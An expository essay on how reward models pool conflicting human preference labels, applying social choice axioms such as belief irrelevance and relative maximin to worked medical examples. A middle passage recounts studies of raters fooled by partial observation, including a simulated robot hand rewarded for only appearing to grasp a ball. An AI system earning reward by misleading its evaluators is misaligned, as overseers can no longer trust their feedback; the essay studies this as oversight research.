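# Belief irrelevance and the pooling of conflicting human preference labels in reward models

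## Raters, responses, beliefs and values

A reward model is a program that scores each response an AI system might produce. Developers train the AI system to produce responses with higher scores. To build the reward model, companies pay raters (also called annotators) to read pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and developers fit the model to those marks. Raters often disagree, sometimes about values, such as how much risk is worth taking to avoid a week in bed, and sometimes about facts, such as whether a drug works. Because a reward model gives each response only one score, its training settles both kinds of disagreement, usually without anyone having decided how.

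Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking, offers a way to study how conflicting preference labels should be pooled. Theorists state axioms, which are conditions a method of combining preferences might have to meet, and work out which methods meet them. One of these axioms, belief irrelevance, is narrower than its name suggests, which is that raters' beliefs about the facts should be disregarded. Explaining the difference requires some terms from both social choice theory and reward modeling.

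### From comparisons to one score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure in three stages. First, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good answers written by people. Next, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The procedure relies on comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

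A label records a prompt, two responses to it, and which one the rater preferred. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label does not record why. The rater may have known who held the office, or may have liked the caution. A rater who thought Zuma was still president could easily have preferred the first answer while wanting the same thing from an AI system, a correct answer.

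*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, with judgments on more than 40,000 pairs of responses from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could search the internet to check claims but could not consult a language model. The team kept the three scores that agreed most and averaged them, rounding to a whole number, but discarded the pair if those three scores lay more than two points apart. They also left pairs with a final score of zero out of reward-model training. They discarded pairs with large disagreements because such disagreement suggested that the task was too subjective or that some raters had missed something important. The first explanation is roughly about values and the second about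 facts, so the filter removes large disagreements of both kinds.

To turn labels into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers response A is one half. A lead of 1 for A raises it to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. In training, developers adjust the scores to make the labels they collected as probable as possible. Suppose 75 out of 100 raters prefer A, and no other comparison constrains the two scores. The best-fitting lead for A is then the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.1. Adding 10 to both scores would fit equally well, because the formula uses only their difference.

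The score comes from a large language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The model can then score responses that no rater has seen. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical recent case. Its developers started from an open model with 72 billion parameters, fitted it to 82,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used its score as the reward in training. They left mathematics and competitive programming out of this stage because a program that checks the answers gives a more reliable signal in those subjects than a model of human preference. Preference labels are therefore used mainly where no program can check the answer, as with much practical advice.

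Leading companies still collect human preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human preference data among the material used after the first stage of training.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who the rater is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes raters interchangeable and treats their conflicting labels as noisy readings of one underlying truth. They argue that where raters really do disagree, fitting the model becomes a way of aggregating preferences rather than just estimation, and that under ideal conditions it ranks responses as the Borda count, an old voting method, would. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly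 concludes that the score learned from pooled comparisons depends on how developers sampled the raters and fitted the labels, and that no neutral "human preference" lies behind it. The same applies to direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a messy process in which fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreement about values all affect the labels. It denies that the formula commits anyone to the idea that human values are literally a single number. That seems right about the formula, but developers then train an AI system on that single number, which turns the approximation into a decision about whose preferences prevail.

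### A response as an act

A label reflects both what the rater wants and what the rater thinks is true. Decision theory has a standard way to separate the two, starting with the disputed facts. A state is one complete way those facts might be. An act is an option whose outcome depends on the state. A sure outcome, also called a constant act, is an option that gives the same outcome in every state.

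For example, an ill person might ask an AI system what to do. Response A recommends a drug, which cures the illness if it works and does harm if it doesn't. Response B recommends rest, which means a week of illness either way. Two states are enough to describe the situation, one in which the drug works and one in which it doesn't.

| | The drug works | The drug does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Response A: take the drug | cure | harm |
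| Response B: rest | a week of illness | a week of illness |

Response B is a sure outcome and response A is not.

Each rater brings two things to the comparison. One is a belief, meaning the rater's probabilities over the states. The other is a value function, a numerical valuation of the outcomes that leaves aside which of them will occur. People who maximize subjective expected utility, as *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) defines it, rank acts by expected utility, using their own value function and their own probabilities. For rater i and act f,

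EU_i(f) = the sum, over all states s, of p_i(s) × u_i(f(s))

where p_i(s) is the probability rater i gives to state s, f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state, and u_i is the rater's value function. The word "subjective" marks the fact that the probabilities are personal. Two people can look at the same act and work with different odds.

Value functions have no natural unit. Suppose a rater puts cure at 40, a week of illness at 10 and harm at −20. Doubling all three numbers, or adding 100 to each, leaves all of that rater's rankings as they were. This is harmless for one person, but it makes nonsense of adding one rater's numbers to another's. The 0–1 normalization removes the freedom by rescaling each person's utility so that their worst feasible outcome counts 0 and their best counts 1:

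normalized u(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

For this rater, cure becomes 1, harm becomes 0 and a week of illness becomes (10 + 20) / 60, or 0.5.

The rescaling makes everyone's distance from worst to best the same length, so a person with a great deal at stake counts for no more than a person with very little. The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If permanent disability is added, and the rater places it as far below harm as harm is below cure, harm rises to 0.5 and a week of illness to 0.75. The rater's ranking of the old outcomes has not changed, but every gap between them is half as large and so counts for half as much beside other people's gaps. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes belong on the list. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that the axioms of Yves Sprumont, an economist who has worked on rules of this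 kind, do not settle this question, because they take the relevant set of outcomes as given.

Suppose two raters compare the responses about the illness, and both have the normalized values just calculated: 1 for cure, 0.5 for a week of illness, and 0 for harm. Rater 1 gives the drug an 80% chance of working, so response A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Rater 2 gives it a 30% chance, so the expected utility is 0.3. Response B has a utility of 0.5 for both raters, since it does not depend on their beliefs about the drug. Rater 1 therefore marks A as better and rater 2 marks B, so their labels conflict even though their values are the same.

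A response can be called an act because, although the rater can read all of it, its value depends on things that are not on the screen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model raters this way in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater sees only part of what an AI system has done, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the options by their expected value under that belief. These expected values replace the true values in the Bradley–Terry formula. The same mathematics applies to the medical case, where the rater is unsure about pharmacology rather than about what the AI system did out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not choose so neatly, and they call the assumption optimistic.

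An early robotics experiment shows why it matters to separate raters' beliefs from their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts how raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on video to be grasping it, and the raters approved. They rightly wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they mistakenly believed it had, so their approval rewarded the wrong behavior. Lang and Forré accordingly represent a rater's judgment as a combination of which features the rater believes are present and how much the rater likes each of them.

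The model fits some responses better than others. If the request is for a limerick, the rater's preference hardly depends on any disputed fact, and each limerick is in practice a sure outcome. Other labels are hard to attribute to either beliefs or values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The label doesn't show whether the confident tone raised the rater's probability that the answer was right, which would be a matter of belief, or whether the rater simply likes a confident tone, which would belong in the value function.

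### Two conflicts that look the same

Unlike raters 1 and 2, raters 3 and 4 agree about the facts. Both give the drug a 50% chance of working, and both value a cure at 1 and harm at 0. But rater 3 cannot afford to miss work and values a week of illness at only 0.2, while rater 4 does not much mind a week of illness and values it at 0.7.

| | Chance the drug works | Value of a week of illness | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Label |
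|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| Rater 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |
| Rater 3 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Rater 4 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | B |

Raters 1 and 3 both favor response A by 0.3, and raters 2 and 4 both favor response B by 0.2. If the chance of each label depends only on these margins, as in Lang and colleagues' model, raters 1 and 2 would produce the same pattern of labels as raters 3 and 4, however many times they repeated the comparison. A reward model would therefore give the two responses the same scores whichever pair's labels it was trained on.

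However, evidence affects the two conflicts differently. Suppose a large trial shows that the drug works for 60% of patients, and all four raters accept the result. Raters 1 and 2 now both value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, so they agree. They would agree at any other success rate too, because two people with the same values and the same probabilities rank everything alike. Raters 3 and 4 still disagree, because response A is worth 0.6 to both, while response B is worth 0.2 to one and 0.7 to the other. They will disagree whenever the success rate they accept is between 20% and 70%. They would agree if they knew for certain whether the drug would work for this patient, since both prefer a cure to a week of illness and a week of illness to harm, but a person who needs advice before taking a drug seldom has that certainty.

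One reason for a pooled score to treat the two conflicts alike is that developers often cannot tell them apart. Another is that a developer who overrules rater 2's opinion of the drug also overrules rater 2's considered preference for rest. But at least one of raters 1 and 2 has the odds wrong, and a score that compromises between them builds part of that error into advice for people who wanted to know whether to take the drug. Much depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes labels that serve as evidence about some fact from labels that carry authority because the rater stands in for the public. A label based on a mistaken belief about a drug is poor evidence, but it is less obvious that the rater should lose their vote because of that belief.

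Belief irrelevance applies only to the collective ranking of sure outcomes, such as a week of illness or a cure. That ranking must stay the same when people's beliefs change but their values do not. Response A is not a sure outcome, so developers can take the raters' factual disagreement (80% for rater 1, 30% for rater 2) into account when assessing it without violating the axiom.

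## The belief-irrelevance axiom and the formula it leads to

Belief irrelevance is one of six axioms from which Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, derive a family of rules for ranking acts. They define a problem as a set of feasible outcomes together with a profile, which lists everyone's preferences over the acts that have those outcomes. An aggregation rule assigns a social ranking of the acts to every problem.

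The axiom compares two profiles over the same outcomes in which each person has the same normalized value function, so the profiles can differ only in what people believe. It requires society to rank any two sure outcomes the same way under both profiles.

Suppose the ill person from the earlier example has a third option. Response C recommends a minor operation that is certain to end the illness but leaves a scar. Raters 1 and 2 still agree about the value of a cure, a week of illness and harm, but they disagree about the scar, so rater 1 values the operation at 0.8 and rater 2 values it at 0.3. The outcomes of response C and response B, the week of rest, are both certain. Suppose society ranks the operation above rest, and rater 2 then reads a drug trial and raises their estimate of the drug's chance of working from 30% to 80%. Society must still rank the operation above rest, because the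 trial has no bearing on scars. Only response A, the drug, may move in the ranking.

Belief irrelevance has to be narrower than its name suggests, because a rule that ignored beliefs altogether would contradict the Pareto principle, another of the six axioms. The Pareto principle requires society to prefer whatever everyone prefers. If both raters gave the drug a 90% chance of working, both would prefer A, and if both gave it a 10% chance, both would prefer B. Society's ranking of A and B has to match theirs in each case, so it has to change with their beliefs, whereas a rule that ignored beliefs would have to keep that ranking fixed too.

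Sprumont had already applied the condition in 2019 to a simpler family of rules, which score an act by a weighted sum of people's normalized expected utilities, with weights that may depend on what people believe. Sprumont proved that if the social ranking of sure outcomes does not depend on beliefs, the weights must be constant. With weight w on rater 1 and 1 − w on rater 2, the operation scores 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w), or 0.3 + 0.5w. Rest scores 0.5, so the operation wins when w is above 0.4. A rule that gave rater 1 a weight of 0.5 under one set of beliefs and 0.3 under another would reverse society's ranking of the operation and rest, although nobody had changed their mind about either. Any two different weights rank some pair of sure outcomes differently, so the weights must be constant to prevent such reversals.

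### Giving up a single social belief

The background to both results is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If everyone agrees on the probabilities, and individuals and society all maximize expected utility, then under the Pareto principle society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Kurata and Nakamura list three complaints about the theorem. The weights have no definite meaning, because anyone can rescale a person's utilities and adjust the weight to match. The sum doesn't depend on how utility is distributed, so it can favor giving everything to one person. And the theorem fails when people hold different beliefs. The economist Philippe Mongin pointed out in 1995 that if people differ in both beliefs and values, and society must still maximize expected utility, the Pareto principle makes one person a dictator, whose preferences society adopts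 whatever the others want.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* describes two ways to avoid this result. One is to weaken the Pareto principle, as *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* does to give society the average of everyone's beliefs. The other is to stop requiring society to maximize expected utility. Kurata and Nakamura follow Sprumont in choosing the second. They keep the full Pareto principle, despite the objection that people can agree on an act for opposite reasons, and let the social ranking take any form the axioms allow.

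Kurata and Nakamura revised the paper in May 2026. The revised abstract describes the same scoring formula and the same two new axioms, weak preference for mixing and restricted certainty independence. Neither the original nor the revised abstract mentions belief irrelevance. The axioms, lemmas and proofs that follow are from the 2025 version.

### A score that may depend on beliefs

U\*\_i(f) is person i's normalized expected utility from act f, computed with that person's own beliefs. U\*(f) lists these values for everyone. For raters 1 and 2, U\*(A) = (0.8, 0.3) and U\*(B) = (0.5, 0.5). Ex ante aggregation means combining expected utilities that people have already computed with their own beliefs.

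Kurata and Nakamura begin with three axioms, which they take from Sprumont with small changes:

- The Pareto principle has two parts. If everyone ranks f at least as high as g, so does society, and if everyone strictly prefers f to g, so does society.
- Continuity rules out sudden jumps. If a series of acts comes ever closer to f in everyone's expected utility, and society ranks each of them at least as high as g, then society also ranks f at least as high as g. The same holds in the other direction.
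- Independence of inessential expansion concerns new outcomes. If a new outcome leaves everyone's best and worst outcomes unchanged, society's ranking of the acts that were already available must not change.

The operation is an inessential addition in this sense because both raters rank it between harm and cure. Permanent disability would not be one, because both raters would rank it below everything else on the list.

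A rule satisfies these three axioms if and only if it ranks acts by a score of the form

score of f = ψ_p(U\*(f))

Here ψ_p is a continuous function that rises whenever everyone's utility rises. The subscript p is the belief profile, the list of everyone's beliefs, and society may use a different function for each profile.

Society's ranking of acts can depend only on people's utilities and beliefs, not on the names or descriptions of the outcomes. To show this, suppose two problems have different outcomes, but each person has the same beliefs in both. Suppose also that act f in the first problem gives the same list of utilities as act f′ in the second, and that g gives the same list as g′. We can merge the two sets of outcomes and keep everyone's normalized utilities. Each person's best outcome still has utility 1 and their worst still has utility 0, so the merged problem is an inessential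 expansion of both originals, and society's rankings from each still hold. In the merged problem, everyone is indifferent between f and f′, and between g and g′, so by the Pareto principle society is too. Society must therefore rank f against g exactly as it ranks f′ against g′.

Much of the derivation depends on the axiom about new outcomes, which is open to doubt. Sprumont questions an even weaker condition with a story about two colleagues who often have lunch together. One prefers restaurant a and the other prefers restaurant b, so going to b half the time seems fair. Now suppose there are ten restaurants. The first colleague likes nine of them equally and dislikes only b, while the second likes b and finds the other nine equally bad. Sprumont asks whether going to b half the time is still fair. Under independence of inessential expansion, the extra restaurants make no difference, because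 each colleague's best and worst outcomes are as good and as bad as before. Some people will feel that the second colleague is now the fussy one and should give way more often. But a developer would probably want a rule whose ranking of two responses did not depend on how many near-copies of one of them were in the pool.

### How belief irrelevance removes the subscript

As long as the subscript remains, society can treat the same utilities differently depending on what people believe. Belief irrelevance removes it, and the score becomes

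score of f = ψ(U\*(f))

with one function ψ for all belief profiles. The proof is short. Suppose the subscript did matter. Then there would be two lists of utilities, u and v, and two belief profiles, p and p′, such that ψ_p ranks u at least as high as v while ψ_p′ ranks v strictly above u. Kurata and Nakamura construct a set of outcomes that contains a sure outcome x with utilities u and a sure outcome y with utilities v. Nothing prevents this, because people may value outcomes in any way at all. They then consider the same people, with the same value functions, first with beliefs p and then with beliefs p′. Society ranks x at least as high as y in the first case and y strictly above x in the second. Only beliefs have changed, and x and y are sure outcomes, so the rule violates belief irrelevance.

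For example, let u be (0.8, 0.3) and v be (0.5, 0.5). The operation is certain to give the utilities in u, and rest is certain to give those in v. If society's ranking of these two lists varied with beliefs about the drug, its ranking of the operation against rest would vary too.

The axiom is stated only for sure outcomes, but it also affects uncertain acts, because the three basic axioms already require society to score both with the same function. Once that function is the same for every belief profile, beliefs can affect the ranking of acts only through each person's own expected utility. Rater 2's doubts about the drug lower U\*\_2(A) and have no other effect on the score of A.

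The score contains no information about why two raters disagree. Responses A and C both have the utilities (0.8, 0.3), but the gap comes from different opinions about a drug for A and different feelings about a scar for C. Each rater is indifferent between A and C, since rater 1 values both at 0.8 and rater 2 values both at 0.3. By the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent too. So within a single group of raters, the Pareto principle is enough to make a factual disagreement count as much as a disagreement about values.

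Belief irrelevance extends this to comparisons between groups. Suppose two other raters agree on every fact but want different things, so their utilities are (0.8, 0.3) for one option and (0.5, 0.5) for another. Society must rank those two options as it ranks A and B for raters 1 and 2. Without the axiom, it could treat the two groups differently, for instance by giving less weight to a rater with unusual beliefs about drugs. A developer who wants to treat factual disagreement as a special case must therefore give up belief irrelevance, the Pareto principle, or the use of raters' expected utilities without adjustment.

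### The two fairness axioms and the minimum

Belief irrelevance and the three basic axioms still allow ψ to be almost any continuous function that rises when everyone's utility rises, such as a sum, a product or a minimum. Kurata and Nakamura narrow the options with two new axioms.

Weak preference for mixing applies to any two sure outcomes x and y and an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half. It requires the act that gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't to be at least as good for society as x or at least as good as y. Suppose two patients need a medicine and there is only one dose. Giving it to the first patient produces utilities (1, 0), and giving it to the second produces (0, 1). Tossing a coin gives each patient an even chance and produces (0.5, 0.5). If society is indifferent about which patient gets the dose, the axiom requires society to rank the toss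 at least as high as either outcome, and allows it to rank the toss higher. A simple sum of utilities gives all three options the same score, even though the toss seems fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this a standard objection to utilitarianism.

The model always contains an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half, however much people disagree. Kurata and Nakamura assume that there are infinitely many states and that nobody gives any single state a positive probability. A theorem by the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov then guarantees that such an event exists. Under these assumptions, "the drug works" is a large set of states rather than the single state shown in the simplified table of the medical example, but the calculations are the same.

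If society strictly prefers the coin toss, it cannot satisfy both the Pareto principle and the sure-thing principle from Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective expected utility. The sure-thing principle requires that when two acts have the same outcome in some states, their ranking must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Suppose society is indifferent between x and y but strictly prefers "x on heads, y on tails" to y for certain. These two acts share the outcome y on tails. If that y is replaced with x in both acts, the principle requires society to strictly prefer x for certain to "y on heads, x on tails". Because x and y are equally good, society must then strictly prefer one coin toss to the same toss with the sides swapped. But every individual is indifferent between the two tosses, so the Pareto principle requires society to be indifferent too. Kurata and Nakamura give up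 the sure-thing principle, while Sprumont's 2019 result keeps it and therefore arrives at weighted sums.

Restricted certainty independence requires that, when everyone has the same normalized value function, diluting two acts with the same sure outcome in the same proportion does not change how society ranks them. To dilute response A by half with a cure, Kurata and Nakamura find a part of the states in which A leads to harm that everyone considers half as likely as the whole, and put a cure there instead. Where A already leads to a cure, nothing changes. Lyapunov's theorem again ensures that such a part exists. Each person's utility from the diluted act is then halfway between their utility from A and their utility from a cure.

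Raters 1 and 2 have the same value function if the operation is not on the list, so the axiom applies to them. The axiom rules out a score that multiplies utilities together, as in bargaining theory. The product is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the drug and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for rest, so rest ranks slightly higher. Now suppose each option is replaced by a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of a cure. The drug then has utilities (0.9, 0.65) and rest has (0.75, 0.75). The products are 0.585 and about 0.563, so adding the same chance of a cure to both options has reversed the ranking. The product satisfies the other five axioms, and Sprumont (2018) had derived a version of it in which each person's weight depends on the group's beliefs.

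Together with belief irrelevance and the basic axioms, restricted certainty independence gives ψ two properties. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same factor multiplies the score by that factor, and adding the same amount to everyone's utility adds that amount to the score. The proof again depends on belief irrelevance. Restricted certainty independence applies only to problems in which everyone has the same values, but the proof must cover every possible list of utilities, so Kurata and Nakamura use differences in belief to produce the differences in utility. They take an act that yields either everyone's best outcome or everyone's worst, and assign each person the probability of the best outcome that produces the required utility. To obtain (0.8, 0.3), for instance, one person gives the best outcome an 80% chance and the other gives it a 30% chance, as with response A. If beliefs were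 fixed and everyone shared them, people with the same values would get the same utility from every act, and the axiom could not be applied to a list like (0.8, 0.3).

Of the two main proofs, the one that removes the subscript converts every disagreement into one about values, and the one about dilution converts every disagreement into one about facts. Both conversions are valid only because the two kinds of disagreement are interchangeable under the axioms.

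The main theorem is that an aggregation rule satisfies all six axioms if and only if it is a relative fair aggregation rule, which scores acts by

score of f = the minimum, over all μ in M, of Σ μ_i × U\*\_i(f)

Each μ is a list of nonnegative weights on people, summing to 1, and M is a fixed set of such lists. Society's score for an act is the lowest weighted sum of people's normalized expected utilities across the lists in M. People with low utility from an act therefore get the highest weight that M allows, and these people may differ from act to act.

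The minimum comes from geometry. Because of the preference for coin tosses, a mixture of two equally good lists of utilities is at least as good as either, so the lists at least as good as any given list form a convex region, meaning one without dents. Because scores scale up and down with utilities, the region of lists at least as good as zero for everyone is a cone. Kurata and Nakamura extend the function to negative utilities to draw this cone. The flat planes that touch a closed convex cone at its tip describe it completely, and each plane corresponds to a list of weights. M is the set of those lists. A list of utilities belongs to the cone when its weighted sum is at least zero under every μ in M, which means the lowest sum is at least zero. The property about adding the same amount to everyone's utility extends this result from zero to every other score.

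None of the six axioms is redundant. For each one, Kurata and Nakamura give a rule that violates it and satisfies the other five:

| Axiom violated | Rule that satisfies the other five |
|---|---|
| Pareto principle | Treat all acts as equally good |
| Continuity | Compare the lowest utilities, and break ties with the next lowest |
| Independence of inessential expansion | Use a weighted sum if the number of outcomes is odd and the lowest utility if it is even |
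| Weak preference for mixing | Take the highest weighted sum over M instead of the lowest |
| Belief irrelevance | Use a weighted sum whose weights depend on people's beliefs |
| Restricted certainty independence | Multiply the utilities |

Belief irrelevance therefore serves only to keep beliefs out of the weights. The concern for equality comes from the coin-toss axiom, and the 0–1 scale from the axiom about new outcomes.

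### Relative utilitarianism and relative maximin

The set M determines how strongly the rule favors equality. If M contains a single list of weights, the minimum has no effect and the score is an ordinary weighted sum, which is relative utilitarianism. If M contains every possible list, the lowest sum puts all the weight on the person with the lowest normalized expected utility, so the score is that person's utility. This is relative maximin. If the rule must also treat people alike whatever their names, M has to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the weights in any list between people gives a list that is also in M. With two people and a single list, the weights must therefore be equal.

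Each extreme follows from a stronger version of one of the new axioms. If the dilution axiom applies even when people have different values, relative utilitarianism is the only possibility and the coin-toss axiom becomes unnecessary. Maximin violates this stronger axiom. It ranks utilities of (0.4, 0.4) above (1, 0) because the lowest utility is 0.4 in the first and 0 in the second. If both are diluted by half with a sure outcome worth 0 to the first person and 1 to the second, they become (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), and maximin reverses the ranking. The dilution has compensated the person who was doing badly, which an egalitarian would consider a good reason to change the ranking. Restricting the axiom to people with the same values is therefore sensible if one wants to leave room for fairness.

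If the coin-toss axiom covers all events, including those whose probability people dispute, relative maximin follows without the axiom about dilution. But this stronger axiom is demanding. In the example of two patients and a single dose, suppose the first patient gets the dose if some event happens and the second gets it if it doesn't. The first patient gives the event a 20% chance and the second gives it an 80% chance, so both think they will probably lose, and the utilities are (0.2, 0.2). The stronger axiom still requires society to rank this gamble at least as high as giving the dose to one of them for certain. I expect most people to find this gamble much less appealing than an ordinary coin toss.

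Relative maximin can also be derived without assuming belief irrelevance. Kurata and Nakamura do this by adding a condition they call social ambiguity avoidance to the three basic axioms. When everyone has the same values, this condition requires society to prefer a sure outcome to an act if at least one person does. Rater 2 could therefore veto the drug in favor of rest. Relative maximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition and the basic axioms. It also satisfies belief irrelevance, because its score uses only the lowest utility.

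### Scoring the drug and the week of rest

For raters 1 and 2, the result depends on M:

| Weight that rater 1 may have | Score of A (drug) | Score of B (rest) | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 (relative utilitarianism) | 0.55 | 0.5 | A |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 | B |
| Anything from 0 to 1 (relative maximin) | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |

In the middle row, the sum for A is lowest when rater 1 has a weight of 0.3 and rater 2 has a weight of 0.7, so A scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Response B scores 0.5 in every row because both raters value it at 0.5.

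With two people and a symmetric M, the rule has a simpler form. If each person's weight can range from 0.5 − d to 0.5 + d, an act's score is the average of the two utilities minus d times the gap between them. For the drug, the average is 0.55 and the gap is 0.5, so the score is 0.55 − 0.5d. The drug beats rest only if d is below 0.1, which keeps rater 1's weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so a fairly mild concern for equality is enough to change the recommendation.

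In all three rows, the raters' factual disagreement affects the result. If rater 2 came to share rater 1's view that the drug has an 80% chance of working, A would score 0.8 and win under every choice of M. Under relative maximin, though, rater 1 could go from 80% to complete certainty without changing A's score, because only the lower utility counts. When the raters have the same values, this rule takes into account only the most pessimistic belief.

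The weights also determine how much each rater's beliefs count. When two raters have the same values, a weighted sum of their expected utilities equals the expected utility of one person who shares those values and holds a weighted average of their beliefs. Equal weights on 80% and 30% give a belief of 55%, which is why A scores 0.55. If rater 1's weight may range from 0.3 to 0.7, the average belief may range from 45% to 65%, and the rule uses 45%. There is no reason why weights chosen to be fair to people should also be the right weights for their opinions of a drug.

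Taking the minimum is especially hard to justify for response A. The minimum is meant to protect whoever does worst, but rater 2 would benefit from the drug exactly as much as rater 1, since they value the outcomes alike and the drug works equally often for both. Rater 2's utility of 0.3 is lower only because rater 2 is more pessimistic about the drug. The protection makes more sense for the operation, because rater 2 would have to live with a scar that bothers them more than it would bother rater 1.

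Relative maximin penalizes the option on which raters' utilities are far apart, whether the raters disagree about facts or values. Raters 3 and 4 agree about the facts but disagree about how bad a week of illness is. Their utilities are (0.5, 0.5) for the drug and (0.2, 0.7) for rest. With equal weights the drug wins by 0.5 to 0.45, the same lead of 0.05 that it has for raters 1 and 2. Under relative maximin the drug wins by 0.5 to 0.2, whereas rest wins for raters 1 and 2. The results differ because the utilities are far apart on rest for raters 3 and 4, and on the drug for raters 1 and 2. If the disagreement about values concerned the operation instead, with utilities of (0.8, 0.3) for the operation and (0.5, 0.5) for rest, relative maximin would choose rest, just as it does when raters 1 and 2 disagree about the drug.

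Suppose the drug works only 20% of the time. If raters 1 and 2 knew this, both would value response A at 0.2 and response B at 0.5, so both would reject the drug. With equal weights, society still recommends it, by 0.55 to 0.5. This violates none of the axioms. Belief irrelevance does not apply because A is not a sure outcome, and the Pareto principle does not apply because the raters disagree on their actual beliefs. Changing M doesn't solve the problem, because every relative fair score for A lies between 0.3 and 0.8, above the 0.2 that both raters would give it if they knew the facts. Relative maximin does recommend rest, but it would also do so if the drug worked 70% of the time, when both raters would want the drug if they knew the facts. The operation also scores 0.55 with equal weights, but there raters 1 and 2 disagree only about the scar, so no trial of the drug could show that society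 had chosen wrongly.

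## Unanimous preferences that rest on opposite beliefs

When every rater prefers the same response, the Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too, even if the raters have opposite beliefs about its consequences.

Suppose a person with a serious illness asks an AI system whether to try a new treatment. Doctors know that the treatment either lengthens life and causes constant pain or relieves pain and shortens life, but they don't know which. Response F recommends the treatment. Response Z recommends staying with existing care, which is certain to give a middling length of life with some pain. Rater 5 cares about length of life and is confident that the treatment extends it. Rater 6 cares about comfort and is just as confident that the treatment relieves pain.

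| | Value of a longer life in pain | Value of a shorter life without pain | Value of existing care | Chance that the treatment lengthens life | Expected utility of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Rater 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.9 |

Both raters prefer F to Z by 0.3. Because their utilities from F are equal, the weights in M have no effect, and every relative fair rule scores F at 0.9 and Z at 0.6.

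Now suppose both raters believed the treatment had the same chance q of lengthening life. F would be worth q to rater 5 and 1 − q to rater 6, an average of 0.5 for any q. Rater 5 would want the treatment only if q were above 60%, and rater 6 only if it were below 40%. Neither would want it if q were between those figures. Every relative fair rule with a symmetric M would choose existing care, because a symmetric M includes equal weights, so the lowest weighted sum for F could be no higher than 0.5.

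Society's ranking of the sure outcomes makes the choice of F look even stranger. Under a symmetric M, a longer life in pain and a shorter life without pain each score at most 0.5, while existing care scores 0.6. Society therefore prefers existing care to both possible outcomes of the treatment, yet prefers the treatment to existing care.

The Pareto principle, not belief irrelevance, obliges society to respect preferences that come from each rater's own beliefs. Without belief irrelevance, the weights on raters 5 and 6 could depend on their beliefs, but F would still score 0.9 under any weights. If society dropped the Pareto principle instead, it could average the raters' values and apply a single belief to the result. This procedure chooses existing care, and it satisfies belief irrelevance because its ranking of sure outcomes depends only on values.

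In a training set, raters 5 and 6 would produce two labels favoring F, indistinguishable from those of two raters who agreed about everything. NVIDIA's filter for large disagreements would keep this pair.

### The duel and the bridge

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example with the same structure. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which means death, at −5, so he should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight. At 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each of them.

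The two men's true chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%, but their estimates add up to at least 170%. Whoever wins, their utilities will total 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 if they stay at home. On the 0–1 scale, calling off the duel is worth about 0.83 to each man and fighting is worth at least 0.85, so every relative fair rule favors the duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

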